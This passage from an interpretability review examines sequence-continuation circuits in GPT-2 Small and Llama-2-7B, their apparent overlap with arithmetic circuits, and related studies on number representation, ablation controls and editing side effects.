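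Hanna and colleagues converted each component's output into token scores, which avoids the problem of reading the stream once per layer. The heads attended to the start year and raised its score, and MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of later years. So in this task, heads move a number to the final position and MLPs compute what is larger. Lan and colleagues propose a similar division for "5" and "6".

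Heads 9.1 and 8.8 are in this circuit and in all three sequence circuits. Heads 1.5, 4.4 and 7.11 are absent from this circuit, which fits their labels, since a prompt with one start year has no sequence to detect. But this version of the circuit leaves out the earliest steps, so heads 1.5 and 4.4 could still contribute to those.

Later studies broke the MLPs into smaller pieces. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP's output with only a few active units, or features, at a time. Recovering most of the model's performance took only a handful of features, but many more of the MLP's own neurons. The features received the start year through head 9.1, responded when it fell in a certain range, and made later years more likely predictions.

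The interpretability company Goodfire got messier results with transcoders that span several layers. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, one feature affected the scores only when the start year was 11, and another could promote 62 after a start year of 90. A third responded mainly to numbers ending in 1 and promoted numbers ending in 2. In ordinary text it was active just before a "2", for instance in numbered lists. Goodfire chose all the features using a single prompt, so some may be irrelevant to the task in general.

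If MLP 9 also consists of many narrow rules, describing it as "adds one" would oversimplify what it does. The logit-lens exceptions are compatible with this possibility, because they involve particular answers such as "seven" and "September".

### How models represent numbers and months

The mod-10 features are an early sign of something that researchers have since found in larger models. A model can represent a number $n$ as a point on a circle with period $T$:

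$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 fall at the same point on the circle, so a number's position gives its last digit. With a period of 12, the months form a circle in which January follows December.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes, simple functions trained to extract information from a model's vectors, recovered every digit of a number with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes trained to recover the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

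Levy and Geva then moved Llama's representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should, for example, turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The circles affect the model's output, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that similar probes for days and months are highly accurate in every model it covers. However, a probe for days has only six examples to learn from when the seventh is held back for testing.

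In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B counts months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, rather than by moving around a circle of months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but at the final token it appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18.

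Feucht and colleagues tested this by taking the part of the model's state that holds the result in one prompt and moving it into another prompt. When they moved it from the August question into an ordinary addition, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus a hundred, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a months question, the model answered "February". In layer 18, 28 neurons do much of the adding, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

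This makes the months puzzle in GPT-2 Small look less odd. Head 9.1 may turn "August" into "ninth" because the model handles the number first and the name of the month later. The two cases still differ greatly, since Llama-3.1-8B is a much larger model and its prompts state how many months to add. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how Llama gets from 14 to February, and GPT-2 Small would need the same kind of step to get from "ninth" to "September".

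## Does the mechanism recur in Llama-2-7B, and does arithmetic depend on it?

Llama-2-7B has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, and its 32 layers contain 1,024 attention heads. If it continues sequences with similar parts, the mechanism is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. Lan and colleagues looked for such parts with the same pruning procedure, but the search was looser in four ways:

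- They stopped after a single backward sweep.
- The prompts were bare sequences, so the search ignored the work of picking members out of a sentence.
- Numerals ran only from 1 to 9, because Llama splits "10" into "1" and "0". That leaves five sequences of four numerals, from "1 2 3 4" to "5 6 7 8".
- A head counted as important if removing it from the circuits lowered performance by at least 12%, instead of 20%.

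The search left about 80 to 90 heads in each circuit, along with most of the MLPs. All three circuits share sixteen heads, while random sets of that size would share fewer than one on average. But the shared heads make up only about a fifth of the 86 heads in the numerals circuit, compared with more than half in GPT-2 Small. The tasks may share less in Llama, or the single sweep may have kept many heads that a second would have removed. Lan and colleagues report no cross-task scores for the Llama circuits, so we can't tell whether one circuit can do another's task.

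### The three important heads

Three heads cleared the 12% bar on every task:

| Head removed from the circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 29.24% | 21.32% | 12.87% | 21.1% |
| 16.0 | 27.02% | 14.18% | 13.74% | 18.3% |
| 20.17 | 56.78% | 40.03% | 27.26% | 41.4% |

Head 5.25 resembles GPT-2 Small's head 4.4, and the evidence for it is better. In this head, members of all three kinds of sequence attend to each other when they are in order but not when they are scrambled. For head 4.4, Lan and colleagues reported that test only for numerals.

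Like head 9.1, head 20.17 attends from the final token almost entirely to the latest member of the sequence. Its successor score is 33.3%, well above the 0.46% average for all heads but far below head 9.1's 87.37%. It is one of only twelve heads that ever gave the next member. If the other 1,012 heads scored zero, the twelve averaged about 39%, so at least one of them scored higher than head 20.17.

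The role of head 16.0 is unclear. In prompts with words between the members, tokens in this head seem to attend to the full stop that ends the first sentence. Lan and colleagues see a slight resemblance to head 7.11 but don't assign head 16.0 a role.

Pruning on sequences such as "2 4 6" again identified heads 16.0 and 20.17, along with a new head, 6.11, which was especially important. A head that only turned "4" into "5" would help little with these sequences, so head 20.17 may do something more general, such as moving the latest number to the final position.

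Only a detection head and a head that looks somewhat like a successor head recur in Llama. Lan and colleagues found no counterpart to MLP 9, and they report no path-patching or logit-lens results for Llama. Whether head 5.25 sends anything to head 20.17 remains untested.

### Removing a whole set of heads

To find out what else depends on these heads, Lan and colleagues set the output of every head in a circuit to zero and gave the model 50 prompts of each type. They used zero ablation because it isn't obvious what a corrupted version of a word problem should look like. For comparison, they removed 100 heads chosen at random, excluding the 16 common heads, and averaged the results over 50 draws. The table shows the share of prompts the model got wrong after each ablation.

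| Prompts | 100 random heads removed | Months heads removed | Number words heads removed | Numerals heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 3% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Steps of 2 | 7.7% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Steps of 3 | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of 10 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Steps of 100 | 8.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-digit addition | 15.6% | 92% | 46% | 62% |
| Double-digit addition | 32.8% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
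| Single-digit subtraction | 12.4% | 74% | 46% | 72% |
| Double-digit subtraction | 20% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

Lan and colleagues take the double-digit results to suggest that sequence continuation, addition and subtraction share circuits. The single-digit results, which they put in an appendix, fit this less well. Removing the months heads damaged single-digit addition more than removing the numerals heads did. If addition relied on the parts that continue "1 2 3", we would expect the opposite. Llama also writes each digit as a separate token, so double-digit problems may break more easily simply because longer answers give it more chances to make a mistake.

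They also asked the model to list the months of the year. Without the numerals heads, the list stopped at June, and without the number-words heads, it stopped at February. Without the months heads, the model repeated February and August, jumped from May to August and numbered five of the items "3". When they removed 86 random heads instead, the months stayed in order in 47 of 50 draws.

### Month problems, date problems and Spanish

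In a second group of tests, Lan and colleagues removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. One prompt template was "If this month is X, and Y months pass, what month is it?" The intact model answered 43 of 100 such prompts correctly, and they kept only those. Removing the three heads made the model get 16 of the 43 wrong (37.21%), while removing three random heads made it get 12.62% wrong on average over 20 draws. When the prompt was for the month nine months after August, removing the three heads changed the model's answer from May to November.

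The other template asked for the date a given number of days after another date. Removing the three heads made Llama get 24.4% of 41 prompts wrong, compared with 9.2% when random heads were removed. Most of the wrong answers were only a few days off. For the date 26 days after August 19th, Llama correctly answered September 14th when intact, but answered September 12th without the three heads.

Lan and colleagues call these results relatively weak evidence, because removing any three heads can make the model's answers wrong. Removing three random heads broke a larger share of the month problems than removing 100 random heads broke of the sequences with steps of 1. The model got most of the month problems wrong even with no heads removed, so its correct answers probably beat the alternatives only narrowly. Most prompts like "1 2 3" fail only after some 40 to 80 circuit heads are removed. Lan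 and colleagues think this may be because the circuits contain backups.

The Spanish evidence comes from a handful of prompts, because Llama-2-7B continues few Spanish sequences correctly. Given "dos tres cuatro cinco", it outputs "6" instead of "seis". Removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 stopped the model from continuing "uno dos tres" correctly, but it failed on "seis siete ocho" only after larger sets of circuit heads were removed. Removing the heads shared by the circuits also made it fail on "enero, febrero, marzo".

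### Shared circuit or general damage?

These tests don't establish that the tasks share a circuit. Each circuit contains about 8% of the model's heads, which Lan and colleagues chose because removing them hurts performance. Some of these heads may be needed for almost any prompt. Removing the whole circuit would then ruin arithmetic even if arithmetic and sequence continuation had nothing specific in common.

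Random heads are a lenient control for this, since most heads hardly matter. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) tested the original Llama-7B by removing each of its 1,024 heads, one at a time. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 2% or less for 976 of the heads, and by 10% or more for only three. At those rates, three heads picked at random would include none of the 48 whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2% about 87% of the time.

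Zero ablation makes the problem worse because it removes even the average output of some 86 heads at once. The paper appears to report no unrelated task that the model can still do after the ablation. The closest example is the list of months. Without the numerals heads, the model could still write and put six months in order, so it wasn't completely broken. But that is only one prompt, and listing months is a related task.

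Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons need more rigorous statistics, more prompts and more random samples. More samples would reduce the uncertainty but would not fix the weakness in the comparisons, because most of the random heads would still be unimportant.

A better control would remove an equally large set of heads that the model needs for something else, such as grammar, and check whether the model can still add. If addition collapsed then too, the collapse in the table would be weak evidence that addition depends on the sequence heads. It is also important to check that grammar survives when the sequence heads are removed.

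Later studies have used parts of this design. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used strings of symbols to pick eight heads in Pythia-410M, then removed them while the model judged which of two states had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed matched random heads from the same layers. Because removing heads can lower accuracy merely by disrupting the model, they also patched in outputs from other prompts and checked that the answer moved in the predicted direction.

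Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, kept the input the same and had five models either calculate an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" or spell it out in words. The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words were similar, while those for calculating and spelling out differed more. Arithmetic and grammar circuits also did poorly on each other's tasks. One spelling-out circuit could do arithmetic reasonably well, which Kisako and colleagues attributed to extra connections included because the circuit size was fixed. Their ten tasks didn't include sequence continuation, but it would fit easily into the design.

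### Arithmetic heads in the same model

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2-7B more closely in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*. They used path patching to find the attention heads that most directly affect the answer to problems like "3 + 5 =". These heads attend to the numbers and operators, and MLPs from about layer 17 onwards then build up the result. Removing the top ten heads lowered accuracy by 69%.

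They also tested whether removing the key arithmetic heads damages the model's other abilities, which Lan and colleagues did not do. On humanities questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 42.9% intact and 42.6% without those heads. So a model can lose much of its arithmetic ability without general damage, at least when the removal is this selective.

Head 16.0 is among Zhang and colleagues' top ten heads, both for their own prompts and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A head picked at random would have about a 1% chance of being on any one list. This is better evidence for an overlap between sequences and arithmetic than the mass ablations, although it concerns the one head whose role nobody has explained. Heads 5.25 and 20.17 are on neither list. The method measures direct effects on the output, so it could easily miss an early head like 5.25. This is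 a weaker explanation for the absence of head 20.17, since the lists include heads from layers on both sides of it, but that head may have ranked just below the top ten.

### How models add, and in which formats

Lan and colleagues speculated that Llama solves month problems in a "common space" by turning each month into a number (April becomes 4), adding, wrapping around at twelve and turning the result back into a month. Feucht and colleagues later found much of this in Llama-3.1-8B, except that the model computes the full sum before it wraps around. Patching showed that even when the model got a month problem wrong, it had often reached the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, and then made its error in turning the sum into a month.

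The 16 neurons that matter for months are all among the 28 that do much of the adding, so the sharing extends to individual neurons. Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers about months with directions they had found using only addition problems. Neither result depends on breaking the model, so they are much stronger evidence for shared parts than the ablations in Llama-2-7B.

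*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a related method in three mid-sized models. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles like those for the last digit with a straight line for size. To add two numbers, they in effect add the angles, like turning the hand of a clock.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that matter most for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems. The overlap was greatest among a small group of top-ranked neurons and fell when the comparison included lower-ranked ones, which were more specific to one format. The measured overlap therefore depends on how far down the ranking the comparison goes, and the same may be true of the 16 heads that Llama's three large circuits share.

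de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether the amount of sharing makes any difference to what a model can do. They gave 13 models 2,000 sums written in numerals, English, Spanish and Italian. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals but only 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format they took the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's own answer, right or wrong.

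The overlap with the numeral neurons was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 expected for random sets. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, wasn't statistically significant. With 13 models, several from the same families, a third factor such as general ability could explain both overlap and accuracy.

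The results for single problems are harder to explain that way. In each model, the numeral neurons usually contributed more to the problems it solved in words than to those it failed. When these neurons contributed little, the model almost always failed, but a large contribution didn't guarantee success. To check for a causal effect, de Varda and colleagues patched the neurons directly and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The numeral neurons' effect on a problem predicted success much better than the random neurons' effect did.

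They cite Lan and colleagues for the finding that a shared circuit represents digits and Spanish number words, but that finding rests on only two Spanish prompts. Their own results are far better evidence, and suggest that the sharing is a matter of degree and rather small for Spanish.

### A sub-circuit for counting down

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) instead started with one task. They closely studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They then searched ordinary text for other uses of the same heads.

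They first patched activations from a prompt for a shorter sentence into a prompt for a longer one. If the model then became more likely to end the sentence early, the patched activations carried the target length. This worked at the token after the number, "-word", from about layer 4 until layer 18, so something in layer 18 had to read the length there. Three heads stood out. Head 18.28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, 18.24 in the middle and 18.30 at the end. Their combined output grows as the target approaches.

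When a prompt contains two random strings of equal length but doesn't state a target length, the model predicts a third string of the same length. It stores that length at the character that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations there with those from shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string. They also compared how the model represents length in random strings, DNA sequences and explicit requests for a number of words. Lengths in one kind of prompt had a nearly linear relationship to lengths in another, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

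To find further uses for the heads, the researchers built probes from the heads' layer and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chats. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haikus. This evidence is weaker, because a language model labelled the examples, the researchers picked out the interesting ones, and they didn't remove the heads to see whether performance on these tasks dropped.

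In the countdown heads, the vectors for the current position and for the target length lie on matching curves, and they line up when the target is near. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, had described the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide where to break a line of text. Lan and colleagues' comparison between GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B is less detailed. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small and head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B have similar attention patterns, but Lan and colleagues did not compare how the two models represent numbers.

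### What follows for model editing

Lan and colleagues did not test any edits and leave the question to future work, so they are inferring from ablation when they warn about side effects. Setting 86 heads to zero is far cruder than any repair would be, and a careful edit might leave the shared parts alone or change them harmlessly.

Zhang and colleagues trained only the 32 heads in Llama-2-7B that were most important for arithmetic. This raised the GSM8K score from 14.6% to 27.4% and barely changed the MMLU score, which went from 46.0% to 46.4%. Training the whole model raised GSM8K less, to 24.6%, and lowered MMLU to 40.5%. These results support the idea that knowing where an ability is located in a model helps to limit side effects. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test sequence continuation, where Lan and colleagues would expect a side effect.

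Feucht and colleagues give the clearest example of an effect that spreads. Two of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B track whether a sum is odd or even. Setting just these two to zero shifted the model's predictions for month problems towards the neighbouring months.
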